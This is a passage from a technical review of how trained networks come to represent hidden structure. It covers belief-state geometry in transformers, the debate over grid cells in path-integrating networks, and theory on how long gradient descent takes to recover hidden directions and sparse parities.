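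This is a strict requirement for a recurrent network, which carries only its current state forward. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that the implication for transformers is less obvious. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could recover the difference when needed.

The requirement also does not determine how the beliefs are laid out. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Cubing every probability in a belief would preserve all the information but bend the triangle. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear layout. If trained networks have a linear layout, training must have favoured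 it over alternatives that predict equally well.

### The fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of ten Mess3 tokens. They recorded its 64 final activations for every possible sequence and used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c from activations a to ideal beliefs b. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or 0.0003 after the network's final normalisation, so a typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

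The pattern emerged gradually during training, and its error fell along with the prediction loss. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. This last result was almost guaranteed, because there are about 88,000 distinct sequences of up to ten tokens, and a linear fit on 64 activations can explain less than 0.1% of the variance in random targets.

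Untrained networks are a stricter control. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that after training, the activations of transformers and several kinds of recurrent network all mapped linearly onto the predicted geometry. The errors were much larger in randomly initialised networks.

### How much of the match is built in

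This is a stricter test than comparing image networks with their own trained kernels, because the target is fixed before training. Ignoring linear maps is also reasonable, since Riechers and colleagues show that the theory determines the geometry only up to a linear transformation. But Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its next-token probabilities already determine the belief. For example, if state 1 has probability p, the next token is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659p.

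A transformer's last step computes the logarithms of these probabilities from its final activations. Plotting the correct logarithms, after subtracting their mean, gives a triangle with bulging sides. The midpoint of each side is 42% farther from the centre than it would be if the side were straight. Any transformer that predicts Mess3 well therefore has a distorted version of the fractal at its output. The linear fit's small error shows that the activations also contain a straighter version, but much of their resemblance to the fractal follows from good prediction.

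Random-Random-XOR is a better test of whether the network represents more than the next token. The process has 36 possible beliefs, which lie in four dimensions, and many of them imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues recovered this geometry from all the layers together, but could not recover it from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

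The linear fit has more freedom here because four layers provide 256 activations, while the process can produce at most about 1,300 distinct sequences of up to ten tokens. It could explain about a fifth of the variance even in shuffled beliefs. Fitting the map to beliefs also favours them in the comparison with next-token probabilities. An R² of 0.95 is still far higher than this freedom would produce, but the paper's shuffling and cross-validation results are for Mess3 only.

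### Beliefs that do not form a triangle

The early work implied that activations should lie in a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of states. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) revisits this claim. Riechers and colleagues studied a four-token process called Bloch Walk. No hidden Markov process with finitely many states can generate it, but a model with a single quantum bit can. The ideal beliefs for this process lie in a disc rather than a simplex. An ordinary network can represent them because each point in the disc is described by two real numbers.

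Transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned the disc. The cosine similarities between the recovered beliefs matched the predictions with an R² of at least 0.99. When the researchers fitted a map to the beliefs of an ordinary Markov model that remembers the last three tokens, the R² was only 0.42 to 0.56. Comparing the two fits is more informative than a good fit alone, because both allowed any linear map.

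### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention layer processes the earlier tokens in parallel. Each attention head adds up one vector per token, with weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derive the geometry that results if attention treats every token as a separate piece of evidence:

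r = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π).

Here π is the uniform belief, x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, zₙ is the token n steps back, and b(z) is the belief after seeing only z. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state produces its favoured token with probability 0.6. After the sequence AB, the formula gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while Bayes' rule gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the formula's prediction but differed from the ideal fractal. Attention weights fell with distance n roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, and the three tokens' vectors pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The nonlinear layer then warped the fractal into approximately the ideal one.

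The formula worked best when the favoured token's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6. With the original settings, where this probability is 0.85 and x is 0.05, ten As in a row would give state 1 a "probability" of 3.1, so the nonlinear layers would have much more to correct. The formula also gets the sign wrong for the embeddings at the first two positions, and the researchers could not explain why.

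They confirmed a less obvious prediction, that a network needs two attention heads to learn the correct geometry when x is greater than ⅓. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with every step. For example, when x is ½, the state never stays the same, so a token that suggests state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce these alternating signs. One-head networks learned a distorted geometry, while networks with two heads whose output vectors were opposite recovered the correct one.

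These comparisons use principal components, sometimes slightly rotated, instead of a map fitted to the beliefs, so they show that the geometry is prominent in the activations, though it is not always the largest part. In one version of Mess3, a single component contained 96% of the variance in the final activations. Because the three states are interchangeable, ideal beliefs vary equally in both directions of the triangle. So either most of that variance came from something other than beliefs, or the network had stretched the triangle in one direction.

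### No proof of convergence

Piotrowski and colleagues do not explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution, and no theorem shows that it does. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) constructs networks whose layers linearly encode beliefs about a hierarchy of hidden symbols, but the construction does not show whether training would find such networks.

The problem is difficult even without a transformer. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025) trains a model that already has the structure of a Bayesian belief update and describes its convergence as an open question.

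### Several processes at once

A real sequence may depend on many hidden variables. Suppose there are two independent variables with two states each, and an observer believes they are in their first states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. A joint belief lists the probabilities of all four combinations, (0.54, 0.36, 0.06, 0.04), and varies in three dimensions. A factored belief needs only the numbers 0.9 and 0.6. The number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of variables for a joint belief, but only linearly for a factored one.

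In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a combination of three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five processes' outputs, but the data did not show how to separate them. Joint beliefs about the processes would vary in 242 dimensions, and factored beliefs in 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas ideal joint beliefs would need 135 to reach the same share. The representations of the five processes occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. Wider networks, with room for the full joint representation, gave similar results.

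The output layer offers a simpler explanation for part of this result. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of five probabilities, so its log probability is a sum of five terms. The correct log probabilities therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, apart from a constant. A network could still have kept a joint representation in directions that don't affect the output, but predicting the next token did not require one.

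The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about the parts depend on one another, so that factored beliefs lose information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, and with enough noise the activations later expanded into more dimensions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards factoring. Stepwise learning could also produce compression followed by expansion, if learning the separate parts reduces the loss more than learning the correlations between them. The experiment therefore does not establish that training prefers beliefs because they are factored.

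### Natural text and larger models

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to generated text. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma 2 2B to generate 400,000 short documents, pushing its activations along one of eight directions at each token. A hidden Markov chain determined the direction, usually keeping the current one and otherwise moving to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights on this text and fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal beliefs about the chain's state.

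The map reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But a network trained on text whose hidden state jumped to any of the other seven directions reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the network had learned the ring. As expected, this difference disappeared when Jerpelea tested only the tokens before the first change of state, where knowing the ring does not help.

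Jerpelea also examined the geometry of the eight states themselves, which concerns concepts, like the circle of months, rather than beliefs. On tokens before the first change alone, a circle fitted with the states in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between their average activations, the most of any of the 2,520 possible orders. The average over all orders is 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is detectable but accounts for little of the geometry.

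In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, prompts containing random numbers from a normal distribution. The activations followed a curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and they conclude that a single linear layout is often inadequate. However, a linear layout of beliefs would also produce a curve here, because the point halfway between the beliefs for means of 300 and 700 represents a mixture with two peaks, not a normal distribution around 500. Consistent with this, when the researchers moved activations along a straight line between the two ends, the predictions in the middle were too widely spread.

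*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for simplices in Gemma 2 9B without knowing the hidden states. The search started from features found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many parts that are each active on few tokens. In 13 groups of features, the activations appeared to fill a simplex. Levinson then tested whether a position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed at least one version of this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. This comparison is weak because there were so few random groups. If the five passes were distributed at random among all 16 groups, all three randomly assembled groups would still fail about 29% of the time. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

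## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Mammals appear to do this partly with neurons called grid cells. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes how the places where a grid cell fires form a triangular lattice over the whole space available to the animal. This pattern is also called hexagonal, because each firing place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

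Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* why this arrangement suits path integration. Suppose an animal walks along a corridor of numbered positions. One module has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, that take turns firing, and another has four, numbered 0 to 3. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second. Wherever the animal is, a step forward activates the next cell in each module, here 2 and 0. These seven cells distinguish 12 positions. Distinguishing the same positions would take 12 place cells, which are neurons in the nearby hippocampus that typically fire in one or a few places, if each fired at only one position.

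In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks trained on path integration, the task of computing an animal's position from its velocity. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found square lattices in square rooms, and Andrea Banino and colleagues reported irregular hexagonal ones. If training on path integration alone reliably produced hexagonal grids, this would suggest that evolution arrived at grid cells because they solve that task well. The dispute is over whether the grids come from the task or from other choices the researchers made.

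### The best maps for predicting place cells

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues derived the grid patterns from the network's target outputs in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and extended the theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their simulated animal moves around a square box 2.2 metres wide, and the network must output the activity of several hundred simulated place cells, each centred on a different location.

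Divide the floor into small bins. Let each row of P list the place cells' activity in one bin, and each row of G the hidden units' activity there. A column of G is then one unit's map of the room. With readout weights W, the network should minimise

‖P − GW‖².

For any G, least squares gives the best W. We can take the columns of G to be orthonormal, because W can undo any invertible mixing of them. We then maximise the trace of GᵀΣG, where Σ = PPᵀ measures how similar the target outputs are at each pair of positions. The solution is the top eigenvectors of Σ, up to a rotation, as in the example that opened this report.

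If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them, so the eigenvectors are waves, as they were for the months. This is exact if the room wraps around at the edges and approximate if it has walls. The eigenvalue of a wave with frequency vector k is proportional to |p̂(k)|², the power at that frequency in a single place cell's response. If the response is the same in every direction, waves with the same wavelength have equal eigenvalues, so the frequency vectors with the largest eigenvalue form a ring.

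The radius of the ring depends on the shape of the response. For a Gaussian bump the power is highest at zero frequency, which corresponds to a constant map with no pattern. Sorscher and colleagues mostly used a centre-surround response instead, a narrow bump minus a wider one. If the wider bump has twice the width σ and the same volume,

p̂(k) ∝ e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²).

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ. With σ = 12 cm, the strongest waves have a wavelength of about 78 cm.

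### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

Any mixture of waves on the ring predicts the place cells equally well, including stripes, squares and irregular patterns. Firing rates cannot be negative, however, and this breaks the tie. Scale three patterns so that their mean square is 1:

| Pattern | Lowest value | Highest value | Mean cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
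| Two waves at right angles (squares) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three waves 60° apart (hexagons) | −1.22 | 2.45 | 0.82 |

The hexagonal pattern needs the smallest added constant to become non-negative. In their formal argument, Sorscher and colleagues expand a weak penalty on negative activity as a power series in the activity. The cubic term is the first that differs between mixtures of waves on the ring. It is nonzero only if three frequency vectors add up to zero, and three vectors of equal length do so only if they form an equilateral triangle. The resulting hexagonal lattice has firing locations about 91 cm apart when the waves are 78 cm long.

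The room complicates this because it is a box that wraps around, so only waves that complete a whole number of cycles fit. If the ring has a radius of one cycle per box, the only available waves run parallel to the walls, and they combine into a square grid. Larger rings contain triples of frequencies that form nearly equilateral triangles. For example, (4, 1), (−3, 3) and (−1, −4) add up to zero, and their lengths agree to within 3%.

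### Which parts concern training

Everything so far describes an optimum. The theory's only equation for learning is gradient ascent on a single map g,

dg/dt = Σg − λg,

where λ keeps the map's size fixed. Waves with larger eigenvalues grow faster, as strong modes do in linear networks. But this equation treats the map as a free variable, as the theory of neural collapse does with features. A recurrent network does not even have a fixed map at first, because until it has learned to track position, its activity depends on the animal's path as well as on the animal's position. Sorscher and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the theory does not explain how training teaches a network to stabilise its patterns and update them as the animal moves.

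The equation also assumes that the readout weights are always optimal. With many units, the theory requires their maps to be orthogonal, but the maps of grid cells in the same module overlap heavily. The evidence that hexagons are optimal is also weaker with many units, because Sorscher and colleagues compare only a few alternatives and rely on simulations for the rest.

The derivation does not involve velocity, so the theory predicts the same patterns in a network that does no path integration. Sorscher and colleagues found them in a one-layer network that receives place-cell activity directly, which they compared with two kinds of recurrent network. All three networks learned square patterns from broad Gaussian targets, irregular patterns from centre-surround targets, and hexagonal patterns when the researchers also constrained activity or weights to be non-negative.

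### How researchers score a grid

To decide whether a unit is grid-like, researchers compare its map with shifted copies of itself, which gives a second map called an autocorrelogram. They then rotate a ring-shaped part of the autocorrelogram in steps of 30° and correlate each rotated copy with the original. A hexagonal lattice should match itself at 60° and 120° but not at 30°, 90° or 150°, so the grid score is the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120° minus the highest of the other three.

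If the correlations at 60° and 120° are 0.9 and 0.85, and those at the other angles are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.5, the score is 0.85 − (−0.3) = 1.15. A square lattice matches itself when rotated by 90°, so its score is negative. But a high score does not guarantee a lattice. An autocorrelogram always looks the same after a half turn, so a single blob with three arms produces an autocorrelogram with six-fold symmetry.

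The number of networks that "have grid cells" depends on the score threshold and on network size. If random maps are independent and one in a thousand exceeds the threshold, 12% of networks with 128 units would have at least one passing unit by chance, as would 98% of networks with 4,096 units. Comparing the whole distribution of scores with that of smoothed random noise avoids this problem. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) made this comparison and found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than noise.

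### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation, optimiser, target outputs and other settings. They counted the task as learned if position error was below 10 cm, and a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. Most networks learned the task, but few passed the grid test, even though it was lenient and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Because the researchers chose which settings to include, the share of networks with grids does not estimate how likely path integration is to produce them in general, and the comparison between target outputs is more informative.

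| Target outputs | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates, or a distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian bumps | No more than in filtered noise |
| Centre-surround, both bumps equally high | None |
| Centre-surround, heights varied within the theory's range | 1 of 1,086 runs exceeded the scores from the next type of target |
| Centre-surround, each bump scaled by its sum over all place cells | Yes, but sensitive to the width and the random seed |
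| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | None |

The fifth type, a "difference of softmaxes", gives the two bumps roughly equal volume. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but the code for those papers used softmaxes. However, the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues does give the softmax formula in its methods.

In the sweep, almost every run with softmax targets produced a single module, and its spacing increased with the width of the target bumps, as the formula for the ring implies. The spacing therefore depends on a width the researcher chose, and is little evidence about the spacing in animals. The last row of the table is a problem for the biological interpretation, because real place cells vary in width and often fire in several places. Networks with such targets still tracked position accurately.

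### The reply and the retests

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agree with their theory, which predicts both when hexagonal grids should appear and when they should not. On this view, thousands of networks without grids are not evidence against the theory, because they did not meet its conditions for grids to appear.

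Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that their objection was to the choice of targets, which neither improved path integration nor resembled real place cells. They also tested the theory more closely:

- When the target's power lay on a suitable ring, networks formed grids only occasionally, and runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results. The ring is therefore not sufficient.
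- The reply had reported that grids were robust to the target's width, but over a range of only 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
- Code released with the reply produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. It used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the units in the relevant layer during training. With little or no such dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position.
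- Replacing an activation that allows negative values with ReLU raised the scores for hexagons, but it raised those for squares even more. The theory predicts that non-negativity should favour hexagons over squares.

The two groups agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both accept that path integration alone does not produce hexagonal grids and that the targets matter. The 2023 theory paper's short summary calls centre-surround outputs essential, but its highlights mention only path integration and non-negative firing. Much of the dispute is about the description in the highlights.

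### Which results are evidence for the theory

Centre-surround targets already contain the grid's spacing, which makes a grid-like result less impressive. But each target is the same in every direction, so the hexagonal pattern must come from something else. According to the theory, it comes from non-negative activity. The hexagons are therefore better evidence than the spacing, although the same ReLU networks also produce square lattices, which weakens that evidence.

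Correctly predicted failures also support the theory, but some are stronger evidence than others. Few networks in the sweep formed grids, so a rule that always predicted "no grids" would usually have been right. Comparing equal heights with equal volumes is a harder test because the two formulas look so similar. With equal heights and a surround twice as wide, the constant map has the most power and there is no useful ring. The theory therefore predicts that these targets should fail where softmax targets can succeed, and they did fail. However, the runs that formed no grids inside the predicted range count against the theory as an account of training. Together, these results support the claim that the ring is necessary for grids in this kind of network, but not that it guarantees gradient descent will find them.

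Matches to brain recordings are weaker evidence than they seem. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) predicted the maps of 778 rat neurons from their network's maps almost as well as from another rat's neurons. But random maps with the same mean and covariance as the recordings did about equally well. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that published prediction scores were higher for networks whose maps varied in more dimensions, which suggests that part of the fit comes from the flexibility of the regression.

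There is better evidence that trained networks use their grids. Sorscher and colleagues found that silencing the units with the highest grid scores worsened the network's estimate of position much more than silencing those with the lowest. This shows that grid units help estimate position in a network that has them, but other networks solve the task without grid units.

Whether the theory applies to animals depends on how real place cells behave. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) questioned the theory's assumptions of even coverage and centre-surround responses. They concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington also see a problem with the centre-surround assumption. They are less concerned about the narrow range of settings,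 since a brain could use settings within that range.

### Rival objectives

Later proposals changed the training objective. Dehong Xu and colleagues (2022) kept Gaussian targets but added a conformal isometry loss, which makes equal small steps through the room produce equal changes in the network's activity. Lattices appeared only with this loss. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) removed the place-cell targets and trained networks to path-integrate while keeping the representations of different positions well separated. These networks developed several modules of grid cells.

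Path integration may still explain why grid cells share an orientation, which the original theory does not. Dorrell and Whittington point out that if a network only has to encode centre-surround place cells with non-negative activity, its grids fall into two groups rotated 30° apart, a pattern researchers have not observed in animals. Training the network to path-integrate as well aligns the two groups. This fits the corridor example, where one rule for each step works only because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another.

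Dorrell and Whittington conclude in their review that three requirements together explain the hexagonal firing patterns, shifted copies and multiple modules: path integration, a precise code for position that a nonlinear decoder can read, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. Exactly how the position code is updated is still unclear, including the role of cells that fire on a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. The reviewers are not neutral, since they proposed one of the rival theories in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022).

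Researchers who already knew what grid cells look like devised all these objectives, so reproducing the lattice is weaker evidence than predicting something new. Older models with hand-designed connections predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioural states, and later recordings confirmed this, including during sleep.

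## Recovering a hidden direction in high-dimensional data

Researchers still disagree about which representation is best for navigation. In a single-index model they know the right feature exactly, so the remaining question is how much data and time training needs to find it. The label depends on the input through one direction only:

y = f(v·x) + noise,

where x has d coordinates, v is an unknown unit vector and f is a function of one variable. A network that points its first-layer weights along v turns a problem in d dimensions into a problem in one. Theorists usually take the coordinates of x to be independent standard Gaussians. The inputs then look the same in every direction, and only the labels carry information about v.

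### How weak the first signal is

Let w be a random unit vector and let m = w·v be its overlap with the hidden direction v. No direction is favoured, so m² averages 1/d, as with the chance value of subspace alignment. A typical starting overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, work out how much the loss reveals at such a start. Their network is a single neuron f(w·x) that already has the right f and must only find v. They expand f in Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, up to scale. For Gaussian inputs, the average product of the ith polynomial of w·x and the jth polynomial of v·x is zero if i and j differ, and m^j if they are equal and the polynomials have unit variance. If uⱼ is the coefficient of the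 jth polynomial in f, the expected squared error is

2 Σⱼ uⱼ²(1 − m^j) + constant.

Because m is small at the start, the lowest power dominates. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is not zero, and the slope of the loss in m is proportional to m^(k−1). The table gives this factor for d = 10,000, together with the number of examples training needs, up to constants and further logarithmic factors.

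| Information exponent | Examples of f | Slope factor at the start | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | 1 | d = 10,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | 0.01 | d log d ≈ 92,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.0001 | d² = 100 million |

The hidden direction is easy to recover when the function is z³, because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z and so contains a linear term. Subtracting 3z removes that term, and recovering the direction then takes about 10,000 times the resources.

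The last column is for online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once and here rescales w to length 1 after every step. Without noise, each step adds about δm^(k−1)/d to the overlap, where δ sets the step size. For k = 3, the overlap would then take about d^1.5/δ steps to grow to a constant size, or a million steps for d = 10,000 and δ = 1. But random errors along v build up to about δ√T/d after T steps, and they hide the signal unless they stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. This limits δ to about √(d/T). Substituting that limit into T = d^1.5/δ gives T = d², with δ = 0.01 for the same d. The same calculation gives T = d^(k−1) for every larger k.

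For runs that start with positive overlap, Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. With k = 3, a run that starts with negative overlap drifts towards m = 0 and stalls there, like gradient descent on x³ in the first section. The point m = 0 is a strict saddle for k = 2 but has no negative curvature for larger k, so these bounds supply the time estimate that the saddle-avoidance theorem lacks.

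Once the overlap reaches a constant such as 0.5, the rest of training takes about d examples, regardless of the exponent k. The initial search therefore uses nearly all the data when k is 2 or more. In simulations with d = 3,000, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z. From random starts, the runs with z³ − 3z used most of their 90 million examples moving the overlap away from zero.

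Knowing f also matters. If the label is z² − 1 and the neuron is linear, the expected loss is the same for every w, so training never finds v. If the neuron's fourth-order coefficient has the wrong sign, the loss can be lowest at an overlap of 0.71 with v, so even perfect optimisation does not recover v.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that ordinary SGD, which does not rescale the weights, also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 2. Smoothing the loss lowers the number of examples needed to d^(k/2), or a million for k = 3 and d = 10,000, according to an earlier result restated in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026).

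### Finding a subspace in one large step

A label can also depend on several hidden directions. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, study labels that are polynomials of degree p in r hidden directions, with Gaussian inputs and a two-layer ReLU network. Unlike ordinary training, their procedure subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, takes one large gradient step on the first layer with enough weight decay to erase the starting weights, redraws the biases, and then trains only the last layer.

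On average, the large step replaces a unit's weight vector w with a multiple of Hw plus smaller terms, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the label function. The label depends only on the input's projection onto the hidden subspace, so Hw lies in that subspace. For example, if y = x₁x₂, then Hw = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0), and every unit's weight vector ends up close to the plane of x₁ and x₂.

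This signal has a length of about 1/√d. The sampling error in a gradient with d coordinates is about √(d/n) for n examples, so n has to exceed d² before the signal is larger than the error. The last layer then fits a polynomial in r dimensions instead of d. In total, the method needs about d²r + dr^p examples, while methods with a fixed kernel, including lazy training, need about d^p. For a fourth-degree polynomial of one direction in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 10⁸ examples compared with 10¹⁶.

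The theorem requires H to have rank r. When f depends on a single direction, it must therefore contain the second Hermite polynomial, so the theorem does not cover z³ − 3z. Damian and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary. Without it, gradient methods need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials of one direction. This estimate of the number of examples is heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

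The target function in the experiment was a sum of the second and fourth Hermite polynomials. The trained network reached almost zero excess error, while both kernel methods learned only the quadratic part and stayed at half the initial error. The inputs had only ten dimensions, so the experiment supports the mechanism better than the d² rate. The learned features were also reusable. After enough training on one polynomial of the hidden direction, the network could learn another by retraining only its last layer, using a number of examples that did not depend on d.

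### Directions learned in turn

With several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. For example, if the label is y = x₁ + x₁x₂, it has no correlation with x₂, so the first gradient step finds only x₁. A ReLU unit that has learned x₁ is active when x₁ is positive, and on those inputs the label rises with x₂. The average of y·x₂ on those inputs is 0.80, which gives the next step a strong signal.

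Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced the staircase property in 2021 to describe functions that a network can learn in this way. They later defined the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new directions the network must discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ has leap 1. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, because after learning x₁ the network must discover x₂ and x₃ together. For one-pass SGD, the leap replaces the information exponent in the sample counts above.

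In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer ReLU network on a leap-1 function of two directions, using 5,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Each step used 15,000 examples and updated only the first layer. The network found one direction in the first step and the other in the second.

### A second step on the same batch

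Real training usually goes through the same data many times, which the one-pass theory excludes. Dandi and colleagues prove that two steps on one batch can find directions that a single pass misses. They assume Gaussian inputs, a batch size that is a fixed multiple of d, and a fixed second layer. They also assume that the activation is analytic, with a nonzero average slope and nonzero derivatives of every order at zero.

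The first step adds a multiple of yx to the unit's weights for each example. When the unit receives the same x again, this term shifts its response by a multiple of y(x·x), or about yd. The second gradient therefore contains correlations between the hidden direction and powers of the label, such as y³. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. This reduces the number of examples needed from order d² to order d.

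The direction remains hard to find when f is even, meaning f(z) = f(−z). Every function of the label is then also even in z, so none of them correlates with z. The theorem does not cover ReLU units, because ReLU is not analytic, but simulations used them. When f was the third Hermite polynomial, two gradient steps on the same batch found the direction, while training on fresh batches did not. Neither method found it when f was the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even.

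Later papers describe this with the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the generative exponent is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, however high their information exponent. Reusing data does not by itself guarantee that the generative exponent governs training. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the learning rate determines which of the two exponents does. For even functions, transforming the label cannot remove the factor log d, but *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that reuse has an advantage there too, so it must also help in ways other than transforming labels.

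Some multi-index problems remain hard even when gradient descent reuses a batch. For the label y = x₁x₂x₃, reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ leaves y unchanged, so no function of y correlates with x₁. The same holds for x₂ and x₃. Gradient descent therefore finds none of the three coordinates in two steps on one batch, or in any fixed number of steps.

### Sparse parity

Replacing the Gaussian coordinates with random bits turns this product into a parity. In the sparse parity problem, the input is a list of n values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The solution is simple to write down. For k = 2, it is |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which two ReLU units can compute. Finding the relevant bits is hard because the product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if that set contains three of four relevant bits.

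With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of relevant bits, so about 15 labels could in principle identify the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this data requirement, about k log n examples, with the computation that gradient descent needs. When the gradients contain a constant level of noise, the number of steps grows at least like n raised to a multiple of k, whatever the architecture. This limit applies to methods that learn from noisy averages. If the labels are exact, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits in polynomial time.

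Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of two to four bits out of up to 30. They tried ReLU and polynomial activations, three losses and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, with fresh examples at every step. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to a solution in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly in line with the lower bound. The loss usually stayed flat for most of training and then fell abruptly.

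The first gradient is larger at relevant bits than at irrelevant ones, so the search is not random. Take a ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1, so that it is active when most bits are positive. For a relevant bit i, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, it gives a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the unit is active correlates more strongly with the shorter product, which makes the gradient larger at the relevant bits. With n = 101 and k = 2, the gradient's size is 0.040 at a relevant bit and 0.0004 at an irrelevant one. With k = 4, it is only 0.0004 at a relevant bit. Sampling noise is as large as the gradient at a relevant bit with about 300 examples for k = 2 and about 3 million for k = 4.

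The convergence theorem uses this gap. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with the hinge loss, an even k, a special initialisation with weights of ±1, and batches of order n^k log n, which are large enough to identify the relevant bits in a single step. The theorem therefore does not explain the successful runs with one example per batch or with Gaussian starting weights.

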